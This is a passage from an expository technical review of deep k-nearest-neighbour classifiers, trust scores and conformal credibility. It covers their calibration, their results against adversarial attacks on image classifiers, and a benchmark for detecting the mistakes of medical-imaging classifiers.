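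Jiang and colleagues describe DkNN as k-nearest-neighbour regression on the network's intermediate representations, and Jha and colleagues repeat the description. It fits the middle of the calculation, though it seems odd for a method that outputs a class. If cats are labelled 1 and dogs 0, the labels of the 15 neighbours average 8/15, or 0.53, and the nonconformity of "cat" is 15 × (1 − 8/15) = 7. Counting the neighbours that have a different label therefore amounts to regression on the labels. The description leaves out the comparison with the calibration set, which turns 0.53 into 0.2.

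Papernot and McDaniel search every layer for an input's nearest neighbours because they expect the neighbours' labels to change from one layer to the next when the network makes a mistake. They argue that an input starts out in its correct class, so if the network's answer is wrong, some layer must have moved the representation towards the wrong class. This argument is more convincing for digits and traffic signs, which they tested, than for photographs in general, because a photograph's nearest neighbours in the early layers may share little more than its background.

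Like any unweighted vote, the count ignores distance. With $k = 2$, the picture at 40 in the earlier one-dimensional cat-and-dog example would get a nonconformity of zero for "dog" and a credibility of 1, the highest possible. DkNN can therefore detect an unfamiliar input only if its neighbours disagree more than the neighbours of ordinary inputs do.

### What the p-values guarantee

The p-values come from conformal prediction. Its original form would require retraining the network for each new input, so Papernot and McDaniel use the inductive form, which trains the network once and relies on a calibration set. The guarantee assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this is a weaker requirement than independent draws from one distribution. For example,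 cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because a card that has been dealt cannot be dealt again.

If the new input is exchangeable with the $n$ calibration examples, its nonconformity with its true label is equally likely to take any of the $n + 1$ places when all the values are put in order. It has only a 5% chance of being among the highest 5%. For the p-value of the true label $y$ and any threshold $\varepsilon$, this gives

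$$P\bigl(p_y(x) \le \varepsilon\bigr) \le \varepsilon$$

Strictly, the bound requires a p-value that also counts the new example, as *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) defines it. This adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, which would raise the p-values in the worked example from 0.2 and 0.1 to 3/11 (0.27) and 2/11 (0.18). Papernot and McDaniel's formula omits the extra one, so a true label can receive a p-value of exactly zero, which the bound rules out. With 750 calibration examples the two versions differ by at most 0.0013, so the omission hardly affects their results.

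The calibration examples must also go through the same procedure as the new input. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020), which derives most of conformal prediction from a few basic facts about exchangeability, points out that treating the inputs to a calculation unequally will generally destroy this property. Training examples are therefore unsuitable, as they were for setting a trust-score threshold, because each would be its own nearest neighbour. Papernot and McDaniel took their calibration examples from the test data and left them out of the evaluation.

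Credibility is the largest p-value, so it can't be lower than the p-value of the true label. A hospital that rejects every scan with a credibility of 0.05 or less will therefore reject at most about 5% of ordinary scans. The trust score has no built-in threshold like this, but the hospital could get the same protection by calculating trust scores or softmax confidences for the held-out calibration set and rejecting scans below the 5th percentile. This works because the control over false alarms comes from the held-out examples, not the neighbours.

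The limit also applies to all classes combined, not to each one. If 5% of traffic signs belong to a difficult type, the method could reject all of them and still stay within a 5% limit. Papernot and McDaniel's calibration set for traffic signs has 850 examples across 43 classes, about 20 per class, which is too few to check each class separately with much precision.

Gammerman and Vovk interpret low credibility as a sign that either the training set is not a random sample or the new object does not resemble it, as when a letter appears among digits. But an unfamiliar input need not have low credibility. It is not exchangeable with the calibration set, so under the theory its credibility can take any value.

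They illustrate the difference between conformal confidence and credibility with handwritten digits and a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. One test image shows a 6, but all ten labels fitted it badly. The largest p-value was 1.43%, for the label "4", and the second-largest was 1.07%, for "2". The method therefore wrongly predicted "4", with a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%.

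The conformal guarantee is that at most 1% of all predictions can be both wrong and have a conformal confidence of at least 99%. If only 5% of predictions reach that level, up to a fifth of them could be wrong. The guarantee is therefore weaker than Papernot and McDaniel's claim that conformal confidence indicates how likely the prediction is to be correct.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

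Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on two datasets of digits, MNIST and SVHN, and one of traffic signs, GTSRB. Their networks were small even for 2018. Each had three convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns, then one more layer for the digits or two more for the traffic signs. They chose $k = 75$ by grid search, so a digit has 300 neighbours over four layers and a traffic sign has 375 over five. The calibration sets had 750 examples for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB.

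| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |

The vote among neighbours was about as accurate as the network. Papernot and McDaniel do not report repeated runs, so the gains on SVHN and GTSRB may be due to chance. Their SVHN network was also fairly weak, almost five percentage points less accurate than the one Jiang and colleagues trained.

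They then gave the two digit networks inputs from outside the training distribution. The MNIST network received images from NotMNIST, which has the letters A to J in computer fonts, and the SVHN network received images from CIFAR-10. Each network also received its own test set, rotated by 45 degrees.

| Network | Inputs | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 33% | 6% |
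| MNIST | Rotated MNIST | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated SVHN | 33% | 18% |

Credibility is lower than softmax confidence in every row, as it should be, but lower averages do not show that it detects these inputs better. Halving every softmax confidence would reduce the 33% for NotMNIST to about 17% without making letters any easier to tell from digits. To separate these inputs from ordinary ones, credibility must be lower for them than for ordinary inputs, and it is often low for ordinary inputs too. On SVHN, the credibility of ordinary test pictures was spread across the whole range, so a threshold high enough to catch most CIFAR-10 pictures would probably also reject a fair number of house numbers.

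Papernot and Frosst also plot the full distributions. All the NotMNIST letters had low credibility, whereas softmax confidence was medium to high for a large share of them. This makes the MNIST result more convincing, because a low average alone could have included a group of letters with high scores. Neither account gives an AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

Credibility also helped Papernot and McDaniel check the labels of the test data. They searched for images where DkNN's prediction had high credibility but differed from the dataset's label. They found an MNIST "4" labelled 9 and an SVHN "5" labelled 1. Other images were ambiguous, such as a handwritten 5 that the writer seems to have corrected to a 0, and two house numbers labelled with the partly visible digit on the left instead of the one in the centre. They found no wrong labels in GTSRB. They published only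 a selection of examples, and do not say how many of the images they found had wrong labels, or whether searching by high softmax confidence would have found the same ones.

The neighbours can also suggest why a network made a mistake. In an earlier study of bias in image classifiers, Stock and Cissé found that a large ImageNet network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten "basketball" training images nearest to the photograph, using only the last hidden layer. Seven showed black players and three showed white players, and the ball was often in the air near the top of the picture, as in the photograph. When they cropped the football out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class showed white tennis players on green lawns, often dressed in white, as Obama was. They conclude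 that the ball contributed to the first prediction, and that this may complement the explanation based on skin colour. The analysis covered only one photograph, and because it searched only the predicted class, the neighbours could illustrate the prediction but not cast doubt on it.

### Whether credibility is calibrated

Papernot and McDaniel claim that credibility is better calibrated than softmax confidence. They mean that credibility "identifies predictions not supported by the training data", which is closer to detecting unfamiliar inputs than to matching stated probabilities with observed frequencies. But they also use reliability diagrams, which test calibration in the usual sense.

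On ordinary test data, the softmax looks better calibrated than credibility in these diagrams because its bars are closer to the diagonal. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge this, but reply that it overlooks how the predictions are distributed. The softmax confidence is almost always above 0.8, while credibility uses the whole range, at least on harder datasets such as SVHN. This reply is not a convincing defence of credibility's calibration. If a network is right 99% of the time, a calibrated score should be close to 1 for most of its predictions. A score spread evenly between 0 and 1 would be far too low on average.

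The spread comes largely from using p-values. When few values are tied, the p-value of the true label is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 on ordinary inputs, however accurate the classifier is. For example, if ten new pictures have exactly the same nonconformities with their true labels as the ten calibration examples, DkNN classifies the first nine correctly, because at most 7 of each one's 15 neighbours disagree with the true label. It gets the last one wrong, because 9 of the 15 disagree.

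| Nonconformity with the true label | Pictures | Credibility | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The accuracy is 90%, but the average credibility is 60%. With one bin for each value of credibility, the ECE is 0.30, even though the p-values are correct. Credibility is still informative here, since the network's only mistake is on one of the two pictures with the lowest score. To turn credibility into a probability, a user would need a further step, such as measuring the accuracy at each level of credibility on more held-out data.

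The claim is more plausible for inputs outside the training distribution. No digit is a correct label for a letter, so any confidence above zero is too high, and 6% is closer to zero than 33%. Most rotated digits, however, still have a correct label. Papernot and McDaniel do not report the accuracy on these images, so we can't tell whether 9% or 31% is the better estimate.

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Papernot co-wrote, criticises DkNN's uncertainty estimate as "not statistically well-founded". This seems too harsh as a description of the p-values, because the bound does hold for exchangeable inputs. It is a fairer criticism of treating credibility as the probability that a prediction is right, and the paper does object that earlier methods evaluate each class on the assumption that it is the correct one.

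Their replacement tests the distances that DkNN ignores. At each layer, it takes the nearest examples from a labelled validation set and groups their distances by class. One statistical test checks whether the average distances differ between the classes, and further tests compare pairs of classes to see which is closer. The method corrects for the number of tests, then doubles the average p-value over the layers, which is valid even though the layers are not independent. A small p-value counts in favour of a class, rather than against it as in DkNN. The method gives no answer if no p-value is small enough, or if the input is too far from the convex hull of the predicted class (the smallest convex region that contains the class's examples). The convex hull check deals with distant inputs like the picture at 40.

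Dziedzic and colleagues report that their method achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and false positives than DkNN or the trust score on standard image datasets. However, their pairwise comparisons are t-tests, which assume that the distances are independent samples, even though the search selected those distances because they are small.

### Text classifiers

DkNN needs a representation of the same size for every input, but sentences vary in length. In *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) used either the final state of a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, or the largest value of each feature across the sentence, depending on the network. They tested the method on six tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive and deciding what kind of answer a question calls for. They kept $k = 75$ but replaced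 the hashing with an exact search.

DkNN again changed accuracy very little. On five of the tasks, its accuracy was never more than 0.4 percentage points below that of the network, whether recurrent or convolutional. On the sixth, which is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the recurrent network's accuracy was 81.2% and DkNN's was 81.0%.

Wallace and colleagues wanted a confidence score mainly to find out which words a prediction depends on. A common method removes one word at a time and measures how far the softmax confidence falls. They instead measured the fall in conformity, the share of neighbours that belong to the predicted class. Conformity is DkNN's vote without the comparison to a calibration set. They also tried calibrating the score as Papernot and McDaniel do, but this did not improve the explanations.

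In film reviews averaging about 20 words, the conformity method highlighted 3.65 words on average and the softmax method 5.79. Conformity was also less likely to rate a word as negative when it is negative only in other contexts. Wallace and colleagues took positive reviews containing the word "great" and replaced that word with phrases such as "terribly impressive", which produced 66 examples. They then ranked the words in each review from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68 with softmax confidence, close to the most negative word, and 7.9 with conformity.

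In another test, they used 15 words that earlier research had identified as clues to the answer in the sentence-pair dataset. "Nobody", for example, is a strong clue that two sentences contradict each other. Conformity gave 14 of the 15 words a higher average importance than softmax confidence did, and the two methods tied on "nobody". This suggests that conformity can reveal when a classifier relies on such shortcuts.

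These results are about explanations, and much of the evaluation is qualitative. Highlighting fewer words does not by itself make an explanation more accurate. When a review expressed the same opinion in several ways, conformity sometimes gave no word much importance, because removing any one word left the neighbours almost unchanged. Wallace and colleagues call conformity a better measure of uncertainty, but they did not test whether it gives wrong predictions lower scores than right ones or matches the observed accuracy. The neighbours were also less helpful as explanations than they had been for images. Wallace and colleagues found that the training examples retrieved for film reviews and sentence pairs made little sense to a human reader.

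### Training representations to suit the method

Papernot and McDaniel left the network's training unchanged, and Wallace and colleagues suggested that a training objective based on neighbours might improve the results. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, tried one. For a batch of $b$ training examples with representations $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the soft nearest neighbour loss is

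$$\ell_{\text{sn}} = -\frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \left( \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\ y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / T}}{\sum_{m \ne i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_m \rVert^2 / T}} \right)$$

The fraction is much like Mandelbaum and Weinshall's weighted vote, but it uses squared distances and covers the whole batch instead of the $k$ nearest examples. The temperature $T$ controls how much distant examples matter, and Frosst and colleagues adjust it during training to minimize the loss. For the cat at 2.5 in the one-dimensional store, with $T = 1$, the other two cats have a combined weight of 0.473 and the two dogs 0.107. The fraction is 0.82, and this cat's contribution to the loss is 0.20. If the dogs were closer, the fraction would be smaller and the loss larger. A large loss therefore means the classes are entangled, or mixed together.

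One might expect a method based on neighbours to work best when training minimises this loss, so that each class forms its own cluster. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's distance loss worked in this way. Frosst and colleagues did the opposite and rewarded entanglement in the hidden layers, while the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative log-likelihood) still trained the final layer to separate the classes:

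$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + a \sum_{\text{hidden layers}} \ell_{\text{sn}}, \qquad a < 0$$

Frosst and colleagues argue that when a layer separates the classes into clusters, an input unlike the training data can still land in one of them, like the unfamiliar object among the cats described earlier. In an entangled layer, examples from different classes lie close together when they share features that do not depend on the class. An unfamiliar object that lacks those features should land further away, and fewer of its neighbours should belong to the predicted class. Ordinary training already produces some entanglement. In the last block of layers in a CIFAR-10 network, they found that entanglement fell sharply at first during training, then rose in every layer except the final one.

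The extra term improved accuracy slightly. On MNIST the average over four runs rose from 98.82% to 99.16%, and on CIFAR-10 the average over 100 runs rose from 89.71% to 89.90%. The published averages for SVHN are probably a copying error, since they are higher than the best runs and match the CIFAR-10 figures. Frosst and colleagues also used an automatic search to choose $a$ on CIFAR-10, allowing both signs. The search settled on large negative values, which supports their choice of direction.

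The evidence that entanglement improves credibility is less direct. Frosst and colleagues say that a perfectly calibrated DkNN would give every correct prediction a credibility of 100% and every wrong one 0%. That would be perfect error detection, which is much more than calibration requires. They measured average credibility and accuracy on adversarial examples of increasing strength. The two were more closely correlated in entangled networks, though the relationship was not linear. A correlation between averages does not show that credibility distinguishes wrong predictions from correct ones within a group.

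To test ordinary unfamiliar inputs, Frosst and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 pictures to networks trained on SVHN and drew a two-dimensional map of the logits. The CIFAR-10 pictures were mixed in with the house numbers after ordinary training but formed their own cluster after training with entanglement. Such maps can distort distances, and Frosst and colleagues did not report a detection rate.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall separated the classes in the penultimate layer and mainly tested whether their score could find ordinary mistakes, whereas Frosst and colleagues mixed the classes throughout the hidden layers and tested unusual inputs. Their findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the best arrangement may depend on the task. Both approaches require training the network with a special loss, whereas DkNN in its original form can use an already trained network.

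## Deep k-nearest neighbours under adversarial attack

Papernot and McDaniel also intended DkNN as a defence against adversarial examples. It could succeed by giving an altered input the right label, or by giving a wrong label with a credibility low enough to serve as a warning. It also has to withstand adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about DkNN and targets its neighbours as well as the network's output. Published results differ widely. On handwritten digits, DkNN correctly labelled 94% of the pictures altered by one standard attack, but a year later an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

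### Neighbours that change from layer to layer

Papernot and McDaniel argue for searching every layer because a mistake must change the neighbours' labels at some layer. The same argument applies to adversarial examples. If the network classifies an altered image of a cat as a dog, the neighbours should be mostly cats in the early layers and mostly dogs in the late ones. Because the labels are split, DkNN either predicts a different label from the network or assigns low credibility to the answer.

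The early neighbours may instead share only the picture's colours and textures, such as those of a green lawn. If most of the lawn pictures in the reference set show dogs, these neighbours will support the wrong answer. Agreement across layers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each layer computes its output from the one before, so the layers are not independent.

Papernot and McDaniel's results on traffic signs only partly support the argument. They counted how many different labels appeared among the 75 neighbours at each layer. The number fell from the first layers to the last for both ordinary and altered signs. Altered signs had more labels among their early neighbours than ordinary signs had, and a detector can use that difference. But the difference is in how mixed the neighbours are, whereas the argument describes a change from one class to another.

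### Recovering the right label

Papernot and McDaniel tested three standard attacks, all of which use the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the whole picture in one step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. FGSM and BIM could change each pixel by at most 25% of its range on MNIST, 5% on SVHN and 10% on GTSRB. The table gives the share of altered pictures that still received the right label.

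| Dataset | Attack | Network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN improved on the network in every row, but under BIM it was still wrong more than 80% of the time on all three datasets. Papernot and McDaniel explain the variation by looking at the neighbours. Pictures from the Carlini-Wagner attack had especially few neighbours with the network's wrong label, so the original class could often win the vote. They suspect that BIM adds features of the wrong class to the picture, which would also explain why its pictures often fool other networks.

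The large numbers in the Carlini-Wagner results are weaker evidence for the benefit of using neighbours than they appear. Papernot and McDaniel ran the attack at its weakest setting, which stops as soon as the wrong class is ahead by any margin. Another classifier, whether or not it uses neighbours, may well correctly classify a picture that has only just crossed the first network's decision boundary. A second network, trained separately, would have been a useful comparison.

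### Low credibility as a warning

A wrong label does less harm if the user knows not to trust it. DkNN's credibility was below 0.5 for most of the altered traffic signs, while the network's softmax confidence in its wrong answers under FGSM and BIM was often above 0.9. When credibility was high, DkNN had often recovered the true label. Papernot and McDaniel conclude that credibility can identify most of these adversarial examples.

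The warning is less useful the more often it also appears on ordinary inputs. Under the conformal guarantee, rejecting every input with a credibility of 0.5 or less could exclude up to half of all ordinary signs. A threshold of 0.05 would keep false alarms tolerable, but more of the altered signs would pass. Papernot and McDaniel present these results as reliability diagrams rather than as detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, so the trade-off is hard to judge.

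### Attacks on the neighbours

The three standard attacks target the network without accounting for DkNN, so Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, which alters a picture until its first-layer representation resembles that of a picture from another class. They assumed the attacker knows the training set. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of the MNIST inputs and 70.0% of the SVHN inputs.

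In the successful attacks they show, the picture had become ambiguous to a human viewer or plainly showed the wrong digit. They take this as a sign that an attacker has to change what a picture means to fool DkNN. They also question the usual practice of calling any change "small" if no pixel's value shifts by more than a set amount, since pictures altered within that limit can evidently confuse people too.

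The second point seems right, but the first goes further than the evidence. Papernot and McDaniel allowed this attack larger changes than the standard ones, 30% of a pixel's range instead of 25% on MNIST and 10% instead of 5% on SVHN, which may partly explain why the changes were so visible. The attack also did more than it needed to, because it was designed to match one particular picture's representation at one layer, whereas fooling DkNN only takes enough votes for a wrong class across all the layers.

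Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, attacked the neighbour votes directly. Their attack moves a picture's representations at all layers simultaneously towards those of several nearby training examples from another class. A gradient-based attack can't use a count of neighbours, because the count changes in jumps, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. They compared three attacks, using the MNIST network and settings that Papernot and McDaniel had suggested.

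| Attack | Accuracy of DkNN | Mean size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | – |
| Towards the average of the nearest other class | 13.13% | 4.408 |
| Papernot and McDaniel's | 16.02% | 3.459 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's | 0.00% | 2.164 |

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with black as 0 and white as 1. Turning five black pixels white gives a size of 2.24, and so does changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.08, which is much harder to see. The new attack fooled DkNN on every digit with a smaller average change than either of the other attacks used. Papernot and McDaniel's attack also succeeded far more often here than in their own test, but the two groups measured the changes differently, so their success rates are not strictly comparable.

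Some of the altered digits had taken on features of another digit, but Sitawarin and Wagner describe other changes as imperceptible, so an attacker does not always have to change which digit the picture shows. They also attacked an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier on the raw pixels, with the same $k$ of 75. Its accuracy fell to 9.89%, but the changes had a mean size of 6.565, about three times as large as those used against deep k-nearest neighbours, and most of them were visible. Using a network's representations instead of raw pixels raised the accuracy on unaltered digits from 95.74% to 98.83%, but it also introduced some of the network's vulnerability to small changes.

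### How much protection remains

Any classifier will fail if the input is changed enough, so DkNN can still offer some protection even if an attack reduces its accuracy to zero. The size of the change that an attacker needs is more informative. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved their attack and measured this size for several classifiers on MNIST, using 100 digits that each one had classified correctly. For the plain networks they used the Carlini-Wagner attack. Some of the networks had adversarial training.

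| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Mean size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Network, ordinary training | 98.8% | 1.40 |
| DkNN on an ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.75 |
| DkNN on its last hidden layer only | 99.1% | 1.52 |
| Nearest neighbours on raw pixels, $k = 5$ | 96.7% | 2.19 |
| Network, adversarial training | 96.5% | 2.83 |
| DkNN on an adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.46 |

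The attack fooled the neighbour-based classifiers on all 100 digits. Fooling DkNN took a change about 25% larger than fooling the ordinary network, while adversarial training alone doubled the change needed. Adding DkNN to an adversarially trained network made it more accurate on unaltered digits but easier to fool. The version that searched only the last hidden layer was weaker than full DkNN, which suggests that the earlier layers help, though that version also used a different $k$ (5 instead of 75).

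Even the 25% may be an overestimate, because a gradient-based attack finds a change that works, not necessarily the smallest one. For a nearest-neighbour classifier with $k = 1$, the smallest change can be calculated exactly, and Sitawarin and Wagner's changes were on average 11% larger than that. On the same DkNN, their 2019 attack needed a mean change of 1.99 and the improved version needed 1.75. A still better attack could further narrow the gap between DkNN and the plain network.

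### Whether credibility flags adaptive attacks

In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner judged credibility "promising but not very effective currently" as a filter. Some of their altered digits had high credibility, and some ordinary digits had low credibility.

Sitawarin and Wagner's later results are more favourable to deep k-nearest neighbours. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops when the label flips, at which point the vote is close and the credibility very low. A credibility filter would catch these inputs easily, but an attacker who knew about the filter would not stop there. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore continued the attack until nearly all the neighbours came from the wrong class. When about 98% did, the credibility was at least 0.275 and the mean change had grown from 1.75 to 3.39. When all of them did, the credibility was 1 and the mean change was 4.03. Changes of this size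 are clearly visible, and the digits start to look like the target class. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility may be a good filter against such attacks on MNIST, but warn that a better attack might prove them wrong.

The threshold matters a great deal. DkNN has 300 neighbours for each digit, so 98% agreement means that only about six disagree, but more than a quarter of the calibration digits fit their true label no better than that. A user who rejected everything below 0.275 could therefore lose up to 27% of the ordinary digits. Few users would accept this, and at a more practical threshold such as 0.05 an attacker could probably succeed with a smaller change. Comparing 3.39 directly with the adversarially trained network's 2.83 would also be unfair, because that network had to classify every input. It might be harder to fool too if it could reject its lowest-confidence answers.

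### Comparison with other detectors

DkNN only counts whether each neighbour has the candidate label or some other label. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, treat this as a special case of a test that keeps a separate count for each class. If $k_i$ of the $k$ neighbours at a layer belong to class $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the share that inputs with the predicted label normally have from that class, the test computes

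$$T = \sum_{i} k_i \log \frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

and a large value means that the mixture is unusual. Suppose that pictures classified as cats normally have 80% cats, 18% dogs and 2% trucks among their neighbours. A new picture with eight cats and two dogs gets a $T$ of 0.21, while one with eight cats and two trucks gets 4.61. DkNN would count two disagreeing neighbours in both cases.

Raghuram and colleagues turn the result at each layer into a p-value and combine the p-values across layers. They then check how well the other classes fit. If an image of a cat has been altered so that the network calls it a dog, its neighbours should be strange for a dog but fairly normal for a cat. The score is therefore high when some other class fits much better than the predicted one. This worked clearly better on adversarial examples than testing the predicted class alone.

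Raghuram and colleagues compared their method with five others, including DkNN and the trust score, on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Two of the five had the advantage of training on known adversarial examples. They report that their method was the best in almost all the tests, and that DkNN did well in some cases and failed in others. For example, DkNN did not perform well against Carlini-Wagner attacks of varying strength. This fits the suspicion that its high recovery rates against that attack in 2018 depended on the weakest setting, although recovering a label and detecting an attack are different tasks.

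The trust score was also inconsistent. Raghuram and colleagues computed it on the penultimate layer, which had worked better than the raw input or the logits. When the strength of the attacks varied, it was among the best methods on MNIST but not on the other datasets. For out-of-distribution inputs, their method beat both DkNN and the trust score in every test, and a method trained with examples of outliers did better still.

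Raghuram and colleagues also measured how much the earlier layers contribute to their own method. The table gives the average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve; higher is better. PGD (projected gradient descent) is closely related to BIM, and here it could change each pixel by at most one brightness step out of 255.

| Dataset and attack | Last layer | Last three layers | All layers |
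|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Including all the layers helped noticeably with the house numbers of SVHN but only slightly, or not at all, with the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. This is consistent with neighbours in early layers sharing a class more often when the pictures are simple. But the CIFAR-10 network has 34 layers and the SVHN network has five, so the kind of picture may not be the only cause.

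Raghuram and colleagues' adaptive attack targets the neighbour counts summed over all layers, which is essentially DkNN's vote. They tuned it against one version of their own method, so it was close to an adaptive attack on DkNN but not on the trust score. It also aimed to change the label by altering the input as little as possible, not to avoid detection. Like Sitawarin and Wagner's smallest changes, it would tend to leave the vote close, which makes it easier to detect. On SVHN, a method that adds noise to the input and measures how the class scores respond had a higher average precision against this attack than Raghuram and colleagues' method.

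### Recent tests

DkNN still serves as a baseline in *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025), which tests detectors against FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The paper proposes auxiliary networks that refine intermediate-layer representations into tighter clusters. It reports that DkNN detected attacks better with the refined representations than with the original ones, but that a detector using support vector machines at several layers did better than DkNN on the refined representations. Frosst and colleagues had argued in 2019 for the opposite, mixing the classes together in the hidden layers, so it remains unclear which kind of representation suits DkNN best.

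These four attacks normally target the network's output rather than the neighbours, so the 2025 results are about detecting standard attacks. There appears to be no new adaptive attack on DkNN from 2025 or 2026, so the most direct evidence on adaptive attacks still comes from Sitawarin and Wagner's experiments, which used small networks and handwritten digits.

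## Finding a classifier's mistakes: the medical-imaging benchmark and later comparisons

Most of a classifier's mistakes in ordinary use involve no attacker. The network simply misclassifies a routine scan from the hospital's own machines. Jiang and colleagues designed the trust score to catch such mistakes, but on images it often improved little on softmax confidence. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested it alongside eight other scores on six sets of medical images, and none consistently beat softmax confidence. Tests published in 2026 mostly gave similar results, and the exceptions help to explain why.

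### Nine scores on six medical datasets

The six datasets differ widely in size and difficulty. The last column of the table gives an ordinary network's accuracy, except for the two binary tasks, where it gives the AUROC for detecting the disease.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Network | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | Abdominal CT slices | 11 | ResNet-18 | 90.2% |
| PathMNIST | Patches of colon tissue | 9 | ResNet-18 | 83.8% |
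| TissueMNIST | Kidney cells | 8 | ResNet-18 | 66.3% |
| BUSI | Breast ultrasound scans | 3 | ResNet-18 | 74.0% |
| RSNA | Chest X-rays, for pneumonia | 2 | ResNet-50 | 87.1% (AUROC) |
| EyePACS | Photographs of the retina | 2 | ResNet-50 | 89.9% (AUROC) |

Two of the nine scores, softmax confidence and DOCTOR, use only the network's class probabilities; DOCTOR adds up their squares. Three are Bayesian approximations: Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and SWAG, which estimates a distribution over weights from the weights reached during training. Another score uses ensembles of three networks, and another uses DUQ, a specially trained network that measures an input's distance to a central point for each class. The other two are the trust score, calculated from distances in the penultimate layer, and ConfidNet, a small second network that learns to estimate confidence.

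Bernhardt and colleagues measured the AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones. They also set each score's threshold to accept 80% of the right predictions, and counted how many wrong ones it accepted. They avoided the area under the risk-coverage curve because it improves whenever the classifier makes fewer mistakes. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so it could look better on that measure even if its confidence ranked the predictions no better. For the same reason, they used the same architecture and the same dropout during training for every score, and trained each network five times from different random starting points.

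No score consistently outperformed softmax confidence across the datasets, even the scores that needed much more computation. Several of the methods that failed to do so had done well at calibration or out-of-distribution detection, but that success did not carry over to detecting ordinary mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other architectures, leaving out SWAG, DUQ and ConfidNet because of the computation they required, and reached the same conclusion. Softmax confidence and DOCTOR were the only scores that needed no special training, no fitting and no extra time per prediction.

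Softmax confidence was hard to beat but not good enough to rely on. Its AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, well above chance, but at the threshold that rejects 20% of the right predictions, a very high share of mistakes still got through on most datasets. A hospital using such a filter would send many correct readings to a radiologist and still miss many of the wrong ones.

The trust score did well on four datasets but clearly worse than softmax confidence on TissueMNIST and RSNA. A possible reason is that the classes overlapped more in two-dimensional maps of the representations for these two datasets than for the others. Accuracy was also lowest on TissueMNIST. Where two classes overlap, an input is likely to be about equally far from the nearest example of each, and which one is closer is largely a matter of chance. The trust score depends only on those two examples. Softmax confidence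 is less affected by a single stray example because it comes from a final layer fitted to the whole training set.

This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that the trust score helps less as the model gets better. The results probably differ because the distances are measured in different spaces. Distances between examples in a table of raw data don't depend on the model, so the neighbours can still reveal a poor model's mistakes. In the penultimate layer, a network that fails to separate the classes also makes the distances unreliable.

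Some individual comparisons are weak. BUSI has only 780 images, a fifth of them in the test set. At 74% accuracy, the classifier makes about 40 mistakes there, too few to distinguish scores of similar quality. The benchmark did not include DkNN, and its version of ConfidNet may have been at a disadvantage because Bernhardt and colleagues did not fine-tune the classifier's layers while training ConfidNet.

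### Learning the score from data

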